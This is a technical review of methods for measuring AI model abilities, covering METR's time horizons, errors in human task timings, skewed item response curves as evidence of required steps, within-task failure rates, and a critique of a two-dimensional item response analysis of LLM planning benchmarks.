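With that much spread, "80% success" can mean either an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length or an 80% success rate averaged over all tasks of that length. Suppose three tasks are equally long, but one is of average difficulty, one is 3 units easier and one is 3 units harder. An AI model with an 80% chance on the average task has a 99% chance on the easy one and a 17% chance on the hard one, which averages to 65%. The two meanings agree at 50%, because a model with a 50% chance on the average task has a 95% chance on the easy one and a 5%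 chance on the hard one, which averages to 50%.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Bayesian reanalysis put the 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty and under a minute across all tasks. METR had published about 15 minutes. The gap between the reanalysis's two estimates is probably too wide, because it treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty. An evaluator who reports that a model "handles six steps 80% of the time" would likewise have to say whether that means typical six-step problems or all of them.

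The same reanalysis modeled the growth of ability over time with four curves, one of which levels off. All four fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Anchoring difficulty to human time doesn't help choose among them, because it gives no information about abilities beyond the range of the data.

### Errors in the human times

Human completion times are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. Averaging several timings reduces the noise, but many tasks have few or none.

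Errors in a predictor flatten the fitted relationship more when the true values are close together. Suppose that true times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and that each is measured with the error of an expert estimate. An ordinary linear regression would recover about 90% of the true slope for tasks that take from one second to 20 hours, but about 13% for tasks that take from one to four hours. For a planning test that runs from 2 to 20 steps, it would recover 29% if the step counts were as unreliable as these times.

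METR's suite spans a wide enough range of task times that noise doesn't erase the slope, but noise still distorts the horizons at the suite's upper end. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high, which tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest AI models. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise to the human times, observing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. The correction cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers any reduction from 0% to 60% possible.

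Other errors instead make time horizons too short. METR leaves out failed human attempts, even though someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take more than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

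The rate of progress is much less sensitive. In every variation ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10%. This is because if all the human times are too long by the same factor, so are all the horizons, and their ratios don't change. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length would alter the trend, and the data can't rule one out. In a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings.

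The choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of this. Removing the publicly available tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because it removes the model's strong results on a few AI research problems. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's horizon. The upper end is more than twice as long as the longest task in the suite.

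METR has since extended the range with tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update also includes work that depends on judgement. In one task, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks solve the problem of range but increase the reliance on estimated times.

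### Working backwards from AI results to human time

If difficulty follows human time closely enough, an evaluator could infer human time from AI results instead of measuring it. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) did this by first fitting a 2PL model to pass-or-fail results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, with 51% of the cells in the response matrix filled. It then used 170 METR tasks with known human times to fit a straight line predicting the logarithm of time from difficulty. The line explained 81% of the variance, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

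The best test was Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems whose human times Liu and colleagues had not used to fit the line. For 92% of the problems, the predicted time was between half and twice the fastest recorded human time. Estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 made from the problem descriptions were consistently too high. The result is impressive, though it covers only problems that at least one AI model had solved. The predictions also explained only 45% of the variance, because they got the general level right but were less good at telling longer problems from shorter ones.

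*BRIDGE* also finds that horizons double about every six months, which Liu and colleagues present as independent confirmation of METR's trend. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the conversion into minutes relies on METR's tasks and the argument for a straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. The agreement is still some evidence for the trend, because the abilities of most of the recent models in the analysis were estimated from the other benchmarks.

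The conversion rate depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Liu and colleagues predict time from difficulty, which gives a factor of 2.26 per unit of difficulty. Predicting difficulty from time and then inverting the line would give 2.74 from the same data. Over five units, the first rate implies a task 59 times as long and the second a task about 150 times as long. The two rates agree only when the correlation is perfect. An evaluator who converts difficulties into planning steps would face the same choice, and the discrepancy would be larger if steps predict difficulty less well than human time does here.

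Estimates of human time inferred from AI models' results also increase with anything that makes a task hard for the models, whether or not it slows people down. A task that people finish in a minute but models nearly always fail would be estimated to take people hours.

### Short tasks that AI models fail

Such tasks are common outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, and METR's January note puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models process images poorly. How difficult an hour of human work is for an AI model therefore depends on the kind of work.

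*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, shows that the relationship weakens within one field. In its 108 tasks, an agent operates a desktop computer, for instance to file an expense claim using emails, bank records and a company portal. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. XLANG Lab classed a task as hard for AI if five models averaged less than 30% of the available points on it, and as easy if they averaged more than 70%.

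| Estimated human time | Hard for AI | Medium | Easy for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2 hours | 76% | not given | not given |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57% | not given | not given |
| Under 30 minutes | 44% | 44% | 11% |

Longer tasks are generally harder for AI models, but few short tasks are easy. In one task, an advertisement drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but the AI model works from a screenshot and clicks where the advertisement used to be. XLANG Lab concludes that trends in human time carry over only partly from software to computer use.

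The evidence for that exception is thin. If the comparison includes all 108 tasks, the percentages imply that the shortest group has only nine. The AI models also did badly on tasks of every length. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, and no model shown completed any task over 163 minutes. METR's formula could describe low scores on short tasks as a short horizon, but it can't describe a task that is much harder than others of the same length, like the one with the moving advertisement.

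Human time predicted effort better. The share of tasks on which the agents averaged between 301 and 450 steps rose from 19% in the group of tasks with the shortest human times to 43% in the group with the longest. Each step is one round of looking at the screen and acting, so step counts measure execution length rather than look-ahead.

### Why minutes are not planning steps

Human working time includes everything a person does during a task, including reading, typing, looking things up and waiting for a program to run. Nguyen and Fithian give looking up a fact on Google as an example of a four-minute task, and this requires hardly any planning. Longer tasks usually contain more of every kind of work, so a long horizon could reflect either deep planning or the ability to complete many easy actions with few mistakes.

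A problem that takes a person longer can require less look-ahead. At two seconds a move, a person who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi needs eight and a half minutes for eight disks and never looks ahead. The same person might take 30 seconds to trace a star graph of depth five back from the target to the centre. The first problem would then take 17 times as long, although only the second requires look-ahead.

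Even if a minute of human work corresponded to a fixed number of human steps, it wouldn't correspond to a fixed number of steps for the AI model. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, compared the time that the five fastest people took on 50 programming and mathematics problems with the number of tokens AI models generated per correct answer. For 20 of 25 model configurations, the number of tokens grew more slowly than human time. On problems it solved at least half the time, GPT-5.4 needed about 4.4 times as many tokens for a problem that took people ten times as long.

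An evaluator could keep METR's method but replace human working time with another measure. Nguyen and Fithian call the general procedure "capability anchoring". The evaluator first estimates abilities and difficulties from the response matrix, then fits a curve that predicts difficulty from an outside measure, and finally finds the value of that measure at which an AI model has a 50% chance of success. For star graphs, the measure could be depth, which the evaluator sets exactly and doesn't have to estimate by timing people.

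That would remove the measurement error but not the spread in difficulty among items of equal depth. For example, GPT-5.4's score on star graphs of depth six varied widely with the number of branches. Its horizon in steps would therefore change with the mix of branch counts in the test, even though every depth was known exactly.

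## Inferring the number of steps from the response curve

Explanatory models and time horizons both rely on a number from outside the response matrix, such as a count of moves or a human working time. Some psychometricians have looked for a way to infer the number of steps in an item from the responses alone. This should be possible in principle, because an item whose steps must all succeed should have an asymmetric response curve.

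### When every step must succeed

Suppose that an item has d steps, that a respondent must get all of them right, and that each step succeeds with probability s regardless of the others. The chance of solving the item is then

P = s^d

A respondent that gets 95% of single steps right solves 77% of five-step items, 60% of ten-step items and 36% of twenty-step items.

This product rule is an item response model in disguise. Let ability be θ = −ln(−ln s), which rises with s. It is 0.37 when s is 0.5, 2.97 when s is 0.95 and 4.60 when s is 0.99. Then −ln s equals e^−θ, and

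P = exp(−d × e^−θ) = exp(−exp(−(θ − ln d)))

As in the Rasch model, success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, but here the difficulty b is ln d. Doubling the number of steps d adds 0.69 to the difficulty, whether the item goes from 5 steps to 10 or from 50 to 100. A respondent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 37% of the time, compared with 50% in the Rasch model.

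Even if the rule held and all steps were equally hard, an evaluator couldn't recover the number of steps as e^b, because b also depends on how hard each step is. Since 0.81 is 0.90 squared, ten steps with a 0.90 chance of success each and five steps with a 0.81 chance each both give a success rate of 35%, so results at one ability level can't separate the number of steps from their difficulty. On this particular curve, results at other ability levels don't help either. If a single step has difficulty c, an item with d steps has difficulty c + ln d, and an evaluator can estimate only this sum from the answers. At best, an evaluator who knows that the steps in two items are equally hard can learn that one item has twice as many steps as the other.

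The product rule makes a prediction that doesn't depend on the ability scale. If one set of items has twice as many steps as another, and the steps are equally hard, each respondent's success rate on the long items should be the square of its rate on the short ones. The Rasch model predicts that every respondent's odds of success are lower on the long items by the same factor. The table uses a factor of 3 so that the two predictions agree for the middle respondent.

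| Success on short items | Success on long items, product rule | Success on long items, Rasch model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% |

An evaluator who knows the step counts can also include ln d as a feature in an explanatory model. If the product rule holds, the weight of ln d should be exactly 1 for the curve above.

### How required steps skew the curve

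To separate the number of steps from their difficulty, an evaluator has to assume something about the response curve of a single step. Samejima (2000), in *Logistic Positive Exponent Family of Models*, introduced a model in which that curve is the ordinary 2PL and the whole item is a power of it:

P = [σ(a(θ − b))]^ξ

Here b is the difficulty of one step, and the exponent ξ can be read as the number of steps that must all succeed. In long division, for example, each round of dividing, multiplying, subtracting and bringing down the next digit would be a step. When ξ = 1, the model is the 2PL. Values below 1 suit items that a respondent can solve in more than one way.

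The 2PL curve is symmetric, so raising success from 25% to 50% takes as much extra ability as raising it from 50% to 75%. When an item requires several steps, the second increase takes more ability than the first, because a respondent must be almost perfect on each step to be reliable on all of them. The table shows the extra ability needed for the second increase divided by that needed for the first. Feuerstahler, Verkuilen and colleagues (2026) propose measures of skew that also compare points along the curve.

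| Required steps (ξ) | Upper climb ÷ lower climb |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.25 |
| No limit | 1.27 |

Most of the skew appears within the first few steps. As ξ grows, the curve approaches the product-rule curve, which has the same shape for any number of steps. Skew might therefore be enough to tell a one-step item from a five-step item, but it is nearly useless for telling ten steps from twenty.

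In the earlier example, one item has ten steps and another has five, and a certain respondent gets 90% of steps right on the first and 81% on the second. If each step follows a Rasch curve, the two items' success rates differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points at any ability. Even at the ability where they differ most, detecting the gap would take roughly 3,000 respondents per item, far more than most AI evaluations have.

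### Evidence from tests taken by people

Psychometricians call the number and type of steps behind an item its complexity. In a chapter of *Quantitative Psychology Research* (van der Ark, Bolt and colleagues, 2016), Sora Lee and Daniel Bolt asked whether complexity could be inferred from the skew of an item's response curve. They simulated answers to four kinds of item: those with a single step, two required steps, five required steps, or two alternative routes to a solution. All the steps drew on the same ability.

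Lee and Bolt then fitted Dylan Molenaar's skewed model, because the exponent in Samejima's model is hard to separate from difficulty. In Molenaar's model, an answer is correct when the person's performance, which includes random noise, exceeds a threshold. The noise can grow or shrink as ability rises, which skews the curve. The fitted skew was related both to the number of steps and to whether all of them were necessary. In a version that allowed for lucky guesses, Lee and Bolt fixed the guessing rate at its true value of 20%, because the estimates converged poorly when the rate also had to be estimated.

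*Asymmetric Item Characteristic Curves and Item Complexity* (Lee and Bolt, 2017) is a fuller study that added data from real tests. In its simulations, items that required more steps again had more skewed response curves. Skewed models have also often fitted real educational tests better than symmetric ones, but this is weaker evidence because a better fit doesn't show that the items have the number of steps the model implies.

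Testing that claim requires real items with a known number of steps. Bolt, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Application of Asymmetric IRT Modeling to Discrete-Option Multiple-Choice Test Items*, found a natural experiment in an information technology exam taken by 648 people. The exam showed the answer options one at a time in random order, and the person accepted or rejected each. To get the item right, they had to judge every option correctly up to and including the last correct one. The random order therefore varied the number of steps for the same question: if an item had one correct option, a person needed one correct decision when it came up first and four when it came up fourth.

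The exponent rose with the number of options in every item. A model that changed only the exponent fitted better than one that gave each number of options its own difficulty and discrimination, even though it had fewer parameters. But the exponents were not step counts:

| Options to judge | Exponent, item 18 | Exponent, item 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | – |
| 2 | 0.74 | – |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
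| 4 | 2.30 | 1.45 |
| 5 | – | 1.83 |

A literal count would run from 1 to 4 for item 18. Item 27, which has five options, has a lower exponent than item 18, which has four. The fit got worse when Bolt and colleagues forced the exponent to grow in proportion to the number of options.

The experiment also does not show that the number of steps can be inferred from skew alone. The model kept the difficulty and discrimination of a single decision fixed within each item, so a lower success rate on the longer versions was enough to raise the exponent. An evaluator who compared different planning problems could not rely on that constraint.

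Another skewed curve, the complementary log-log, suits items that a respondent can solve by any one of several routes:

P = 1 − exp(−exp(θ − b))

This curve is the mirror image of the product-rule curve. A respondent fails only if every route fails, so more routes make the item easier. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) uses this curve for school tests, including mathematics questions that allow different solution strategies.

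The complementary log-log model has only one parameter per item, like the Rasch model, so it needs fewer respondents than models with a separate skew parameter for each item, which usually need at least 1,000. But it gives every item the same fixed skew, so it can't estimate how many routes an item has. The product-rule curve, which psychometricians call the negative log-log, has the same limitation. Many planning problems also combine the two patterns. In Blocksworld, for example, a problem may have several valid plans, each a series of required actions.

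### How the ability scale can hide skew

The skew of a single response curve depends on the ability scale, which is partly set by convention. Stretching the upper end of the scale turns a symmetric curve into a skewed one, and compressing it can do the reverse. If most items in a test are skewed in the same direction, a symmetric model can fit them fairly well by compressing the top of the scale. Bolt and Liao (2022), in *Item Complexity*, warn that systematic skew is therefore easy to miss.

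A related problem is that different parameter values in the exponent model can predict exactly the same answers when the model treats each respondent's ability as a separate unknown. González, Bazán and Curi (2025) prove this in *Identifiability analysis of the fixed-effects one-parameter logistic positive exponent model*, even for the simplest version, in which all steps have the same discrimination. More data would not settle which values are right. An analyst can get an answer by adding assumptions, such as a normal distribution of abilities, but the estimated number of steps may then depend on those assumptions. They are hard to justify for AI models, because evaluators choose which models to include and many of the models are related.

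Compression of the scale can also distort comparisons between respondents. Yen (1985), in *Increasing Item Complexity*, studied why the average discrimination of items often rose as educational tests became harder, while the spread of abilities and difficulties fell. She suspected that the harder items were also more complex. To test this explanation of "scale shrinkage", she worked out what would happen if the answers depended on several abilities but the analyst fitted a model with one. She correctly predicted the shrinkage in several simulated data sets.

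Bolt and Liao show that required steps can produce a similar effect with a single ability. They suggest it as a likely reason that pupils' measured gains in subjects such as mathematics slow in later school years. The same pattern appeared in the technology exam, where the strongest candidates' abilities were more spread out under the exponent model than under the 2PL.

The effect could make steady progress in AI models look like a slowdown. Suppose the log odds of getting a single step right rise by one unit with each of four new releases, from 2 to 6. On a scale that gives a twenty-step item an ordinary Rasch curve, the gains are 2.0, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0. Neither scale is uniquely correct, so an evaluator shouldn't conclude from Rasch abilities alone that progress in planning is slowing.

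### Retries and error correction

The product rule also assumes that one wrong step makes the whole item wrong, but a model that notices its mistakes can often repair them. If a model gets 95% of steps right at the first try and fixes 80% of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99%. It then solves 82% of twenty-step items instead of 36%. A model without error correction would score about 82% on four-step items, so an evaluator who assumed 95% per step would infer that the twenty-step items took about four steps.

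Starting again from scratch changes the shape of the curve too. With three independent attempts and a reliable way to recognise a correct plan, the chance of success becomes

P = 1 − (1 − s^d)³

If a model can make three independent attempts at a twenty-step item and needs only one to succeed, 95% reliability per step gives a success rate of 74%, up from 36% with one attempt. Needing every step to succeed stretches the upper part of the response curve, while needing only one successful attempt stretches the lower part, so the two effects partly cancel. Suppose each step follows a Rasch curve. With one attempt, the ability gain needed to go from 50% to 75% success is 1.25 times the gain needed to go from 25% to 50%. With three attempts the ratio falls to 1.09, which is below the 1.12 for a single attempt at a two-step item. A large reasoning budget that leaves room for retries can therefore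 make an item with many steps look like one with few.

AI models have become better at recovering from errors. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 model and a newer model, and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes, while the older one tended to repeat actions that had not worked. If the number of steps is inferred from success rates, such an improvement would look like a reduction in the number of steps, unless each model is allowed its own rate of recovery.

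### Do AI models fail at a constant rate?

No published study seems to estimate skew item by item on an AI benchmark, though one may exist. The closest work fits product-rule curves to METR's results, using human working time in place of the number of steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. The agent's success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the chance of success, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. This is the product-rule curve with a difficulty of ln t, where t is the time the task would take a person.

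Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one parameter per model instead of two, but he made no formal comparison. He took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. Human success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. People solved about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, compared with a predicted 6% at 12 hours. Ord noted that people might be better at correcting mistakes, or that the slower decline might come from averaging over people of different ability.

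A constant failure rate also predicts that a model's 80% horizon is 3.1 times shorter than its 50% horizon. METR's researchers found it 4 to 6 times shorter. Ord has since changed his mind, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a half-life and that their failure rate falls as they get further into a task. The newer analyses use the curve

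P = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

where c sets the time scale. A value of κ = 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower value means a falling one. Estimates for leading AI models range from 0.6 to 0.9, and the estimate for people is about 0.37. On the product-rule scale, κ is the weight of log time in the difficulty, so these estimates fall short of the predicted weight of 1.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that such curves can't establish that the failure rate falls during a task, because averaging over tasks of equal length but different difficulty produces the same pattern. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time on half of the tasks and 80% of the time on the other half. Its average success is 64% at five steps, 51% at ten and 41% at twenty. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, doubling the number of steps would square the success rate, so 64% at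 five steps would imply 41% at ten, and 51% at ten would imply 26% at twenty. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task, because the model has failed most of the hard tasks by ten steps and the easy ones account for nearly all the later successes.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding four times in a row at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally demanding four-hour task. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In METR's data, it is shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 within a typical task, which would mean that the failure rate rises as the task goes on.

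This conclusion holds only if the first hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm that, because each task has only one length. Zhao tested the assumption on a synthetic problem in which a model repeatedly multiplies a number by one given value and adds another. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version were identical to the 24-step version.

In each of three experiments, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, 100 problems in 24-step and 48-step versions and ran each version eight times. The model completed the first 24 steps correctly 13 to 16 percentage points less often in the 48-step version. In a fourth experiment, with 48 and 96 steps, gpt-oss-20b was also less accurate on the shared steps in the longer version. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The drop also occurred when no calculation depended on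 an earlier result.

Errors also became more frequent within a run. If the second half of a problem were no riskier than the first, the chance of completing all 48 steps would be at least the square of the chance of completing the first 24. On average, Qwen3-8B fell short of that by 50 to 63 percentage points, and gpt-oss-20b fell short by 13 points on its longer problems. For these models and this task, the success rate per step changes within a run and also depends on the length of the whole problem. Zhao points to other controlled experiments on how errors develop within a task, including work by Sinha and colleagues, who wrote *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025).

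All of this evidence concerns execution more than planning. In Zhao's problems, the prompt specifies every calculation and the model never has to look ahead. METR's tasks involve some planning, but the time humans take to complete them doesn't measure planning separately from other work.

The star-graph results for GPT-5.4 suggest that the product rule is even less suitable for look-ahead without written reasoning. If the model's score of at least 0.98 at depth 4 were a success rate and each link carried the same risk of error, the product rule would predict at least 0.97 at depth 6, but the model scored 0.76 at best. A limit on how many links the model can follow in one forward pass would explain this drop.

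## Whether planning is one ability or several

The product rule treats every step of an item as a test of the same ability, but planning may draw on several. For instance, a solver has to know both what each action requires and which situations can ever arise to name an action that will never be possible. Multidimensional item response theory gives each respondent a separate ability for each kind of requirement, written θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and uses a rule to combine them.

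### Can one ability make up for another?

In a compensatory model, the abilities add up:

P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

The loadings a₁ and a₂ set how much the item depends on each ability, and d is its difficulty. In a noncompensatory model, the respondent must pass a separate hurdle for each ability, and the chances multiply:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

The item now has two difficulties, one per ability. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of an equation that contains fractions. A pupil who can handle only fractions, or only equations, will not solve it.

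The table compares the two rules for three invented respondents. The compensatory item has loadings of 1 and a difficulty of 2, and the noncompensatory item has two difficulties, both 0.

| Respondent | θ₁ | θ₂ | Compensatory | Noncompensatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 | 50% | 53% |
| E | 3 | −1 | 50% | 26% |
| F | 5 | −1 | 88% | 27% |

The two rules give nearly the same chance of success for D, whose abilities are balanced. F's extra strength in the first ability raises the compensatory chance from 50% to 88%, but the noncompensatory chance barely changes, because F still has only a 27% chance of meeting the demand on the second ability.

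Most respondents in a typical test resemble D, which makes the rules hard to tell apart. Tamano and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which both models fitted noncompensatory data about equally well on average, especially when the two abilities were strongly correlated. But the compensatory model underestimates the stronger ability of lopsided respondents like E and F. Noncompensatory models also need more data. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) cites earlier work in which they required many respondents and still gave less precise estimates than compensatory ones.

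### Eight kinds of question about planning

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Monash University (2026) used item response models to ask whether language models perform unevenly on planning questions because some questions are harder or because the questions require different abilities.

The questions come from *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which splits planning into eight types of open-ended question. Each type has 130 questions, ten from each of 13 planning domains, for a total of 1,040. A program checks the answers, sometimes by running a planner.

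Huang and colleagues tested openly available models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The models worked under up to three conditions:

- Direct: the model answers without written reasoning.
- Written reasoning: the model may reason for up to 16,384 tokens first.
- Scratchpad: the model also keeps files of situations to explore, situations already visited and dead ends.

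The first version of the study, from July 2026, tested nine models under all three conditions, giving 27 respondents. An October revision has eleven models but only 30 respondents, because just eight of them used the scratchpad. The figures below come from the first version unless stated otherwise.

Huang and colleagues preferred a noncompensatory model with two dimensions. The table gives the average difficulty of each question type on each dimension, where positive numbers mean harder than average.

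| Type | What the question asks for | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | every action possible now | +2.74 | +0.43 |
| Next action | an action that brings the goal one step closer | +0.98 | −0.09 |
| Validation | the first impossible action in a given plan | +0.47 | −2.10 |
| Progression | everything that one action changes | +0.19 | −1.50 |
| Action reachability | an action that can never become possible | +0.05 | +4.86 |
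| Landmarks | a fact that must become true in every plan | −1.24 | +0.79 |
| Justification | a given plan without its unnecessary actions | −1.28 | −2.69 |
| Reachability | a fact that can never become true | −1.90 | +0.31 |

Huang and colleagues call the first dimension operational reasoning, the ability to judge whether an action is possible and what it changes. They call the second structural enumeration, the ability to reason about everything that could happen from a given starting point. The difficulty of applicability is mainly in operational reasoning, while the difficulty of action reachability is almost entirely in structural enumeration.

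These names are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. Before fitting any model, the team tagged each question type with features such as "requires search". Items with that tag were harder on the second dimension, with a correlation of 0.585 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁶. But every item inherits the tag of its type, so the 1,040 items provide only eight independent cases. There are 70 ways to assign the search tag to four of the eight types, and 4 of them, or about 6%, would match the ranking on the second dimension at least as well as the team's choice. The opposite correlation for the tag "verification" adds no evidence, because that tag marks exactly the four types that lack the search tag.

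The scoring rules also affect the difficulties. An applicability answer counts as correct only if it lists every possible action and no others. When Kokel and colleagues gave partial credit instead, Mixtral 8x22B's score rose from 10% to 38%. Applicability is therefore hard on the "operational" dimension partly because it requires a complete list.

Huang and colleagues illustrate weak structural enumeration with a failure that is also ambiguous. In a delivery problem, the model had to name an action that could never become possible. It chose a flight between two airports because it had wrongly concluded that one of them wasn't an airport. That flight was possible immediately, so the operational skill of checking whether an action can be taken now would have exposed the mistake.

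### How many dimensions the data support

Huang and colleagues compared models with one to four dimensions.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 1,089 | 21,244.7 | 21,459.5 | 0.3571 |
| 2, compensatory | 2,178 | 23,032.8 | 23,462.3 | 0.3528 |
| 2, noncompensatory | 2,178 | 20,978.2 | 21,407.8 | 0.3249 |
| 3, compensatory | 3,267 | 25,070.6 | 25,714.9 | 0.3518 |
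| 3, noncompensatory | 3,267 | 22,823.8 | 23,468.1 | 0.3208 |
| 4, compensatory | 4,356 | 27,170.9 | 28,030.0 | 0.3522 |
| 4, noncompensatory | 4,356 | 24,773.3 | 25,632.4 | 0.3194 |

Lower is better in the last three columns. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, L is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the observed answers, and n is the sample size. The held-out error measures how badly the model predicts answers withheld from the fit.

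The two-dimensional noncompensatory model has the lowest AIC and BIC. Huang and colleagues also observe that the two-dimensional compensatory model hardly improves on the one-dimensional model, and infer that strength in one planning ability can't fully offset weakness in the other.

That inference fails if they fitted the compensatory formula as printed, which has no loadings:

P = σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − d)

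Only the sum of the abilities matters in this formula, so a respondent with abilities of 2 and 0 has the same chance of success on every item as one with 1 and 1. The formula is the Rasch model with each ability written as a sum, so it could hardly have done better than a one-dimensional model. Its slight advantage in held-out error probably comes from the priors, which constrain a difficulty less tightly when it has two parts. A fair test would give each item its own loadings, as in Tamano and colleagues' version.

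The comparison lacks a second control. Multiplying two response curves gives a skewed curve even if both depend on the same ability, as with items that have two required steps, so some of the improvement could come from the curve's shape rather than from a second ability. An evaluator could check this by fitting the noncompensatory formula with θ₁ and θ₂ forced to be equal.

The BIC column has a different problem, which a short calculation from the published table brings out. Subtracting the two formulas gives

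BIC − AIC = k(ln n − 2)

For the one-dimensional model, BIC exceeds AIC by 214.8. Dividing by the 1,089 parameters gives ln n − 2 = 0.197, so n is 9. Every other row gives the same n. The original data cover nine models, but they contain 27 respondents and 28,080 responses (27 × 1,040). BIC can be recomputed with other sample sizes because the AIC values also give −2 ln L for each fitted model. Huang and colleagues do not report these alternatives.

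| Sample size n | BIC, 1 dimension | BIC, 2 dimensions, noncompensatory | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (as published) | 21,459.5 | 21,407.8 | 2 dimensions, by 52 |
| 27 respondents | 22,656 | 23,801 | 1 dimension, by 1,145 |
| 28,080 responses | 30,221 | 38,931 | 1 dimension, by 8,710 |

With the revision's 30 respondents as n, the one-dimensional model's BIC would be lower by 1,259. The second dimension lowers −2 ln L by 2,444.5 but adds 1,089 parameters, so it lowers the BIC only when ln n is below 2.245. The one-dimensional model therefore has the lower BIC for any n of 10 or more.

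BIC is an approximation for samples that are large compared with the number of parameters, so it cannot be trusted with nine models and more than a thousand parameters. There is some case for setting the sample size to the number of models rather than the number of runs, since three runs of the same model are not three independent respondents.

AIC's penalty doesn't depend on n, and AIC still favors two dimensions by 266.5. But each item and respondent adds parameters, and *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2020) warns that both criteria may be unsuitable in that situation and proposes a replacement. The priors also make the effective number of parameters smaller than the number used in the penalties.

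Cross-validation compares models without counting their parameters. Huang and colleagues hid a fifth of the cells in the response matrix, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden cells, repeating this until every cell had been hidden once. For the hidden cells, the one-dimensional model typically gave the actual answer a probability of 70.0%, compared with 72.3% for two noncompensatory dimensions and 72.7% for four. The share of answers predicted correctly rose from 84.7% with one dimension to 86.1% with two and 86.3% with four. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) chooses the number of dimensions in much the same way.

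Two dimensions do better than one in cross-validation. Four do better still, but the gain is much smaller, and Huang and colleagues chose two for simplicity.

This is the best evidence in the study for more than one ability, but it is a lenient test. When the hidden cell is a Qwen model's answer with written reasoning, the fit can still use that model's direct answer to the same question and the answers of the other four Qwen models. Because five of the nine models are from the Qwen family, a second dimension might partly reflect patterns specific to that family. *Autoencoded sparse Bayesian in-IRT factorization, calibration, and amortized inference* (2022), which analyzes a work-disability questionnaire, holds out whole people for this reason. The equivalent here would be to hold out an entire model family. The revised paper also acknowledges that it doesn't report how much the errors varied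 between rounds of cross-validation.

Other checks in the study are less informative. The two-dimensional model fitted better with the real question types than with any of 1,000 random reassignments of the type labels, but this would also happen if planning were one ability and some types were harder. Principal component analysis, which summarises correlated scores, found that the first component explained 62% of the variance and the second 25%. A single ability can also produce a second component, because success rates on easy questions level off at ability levels where success rates on hard questions are still rising.

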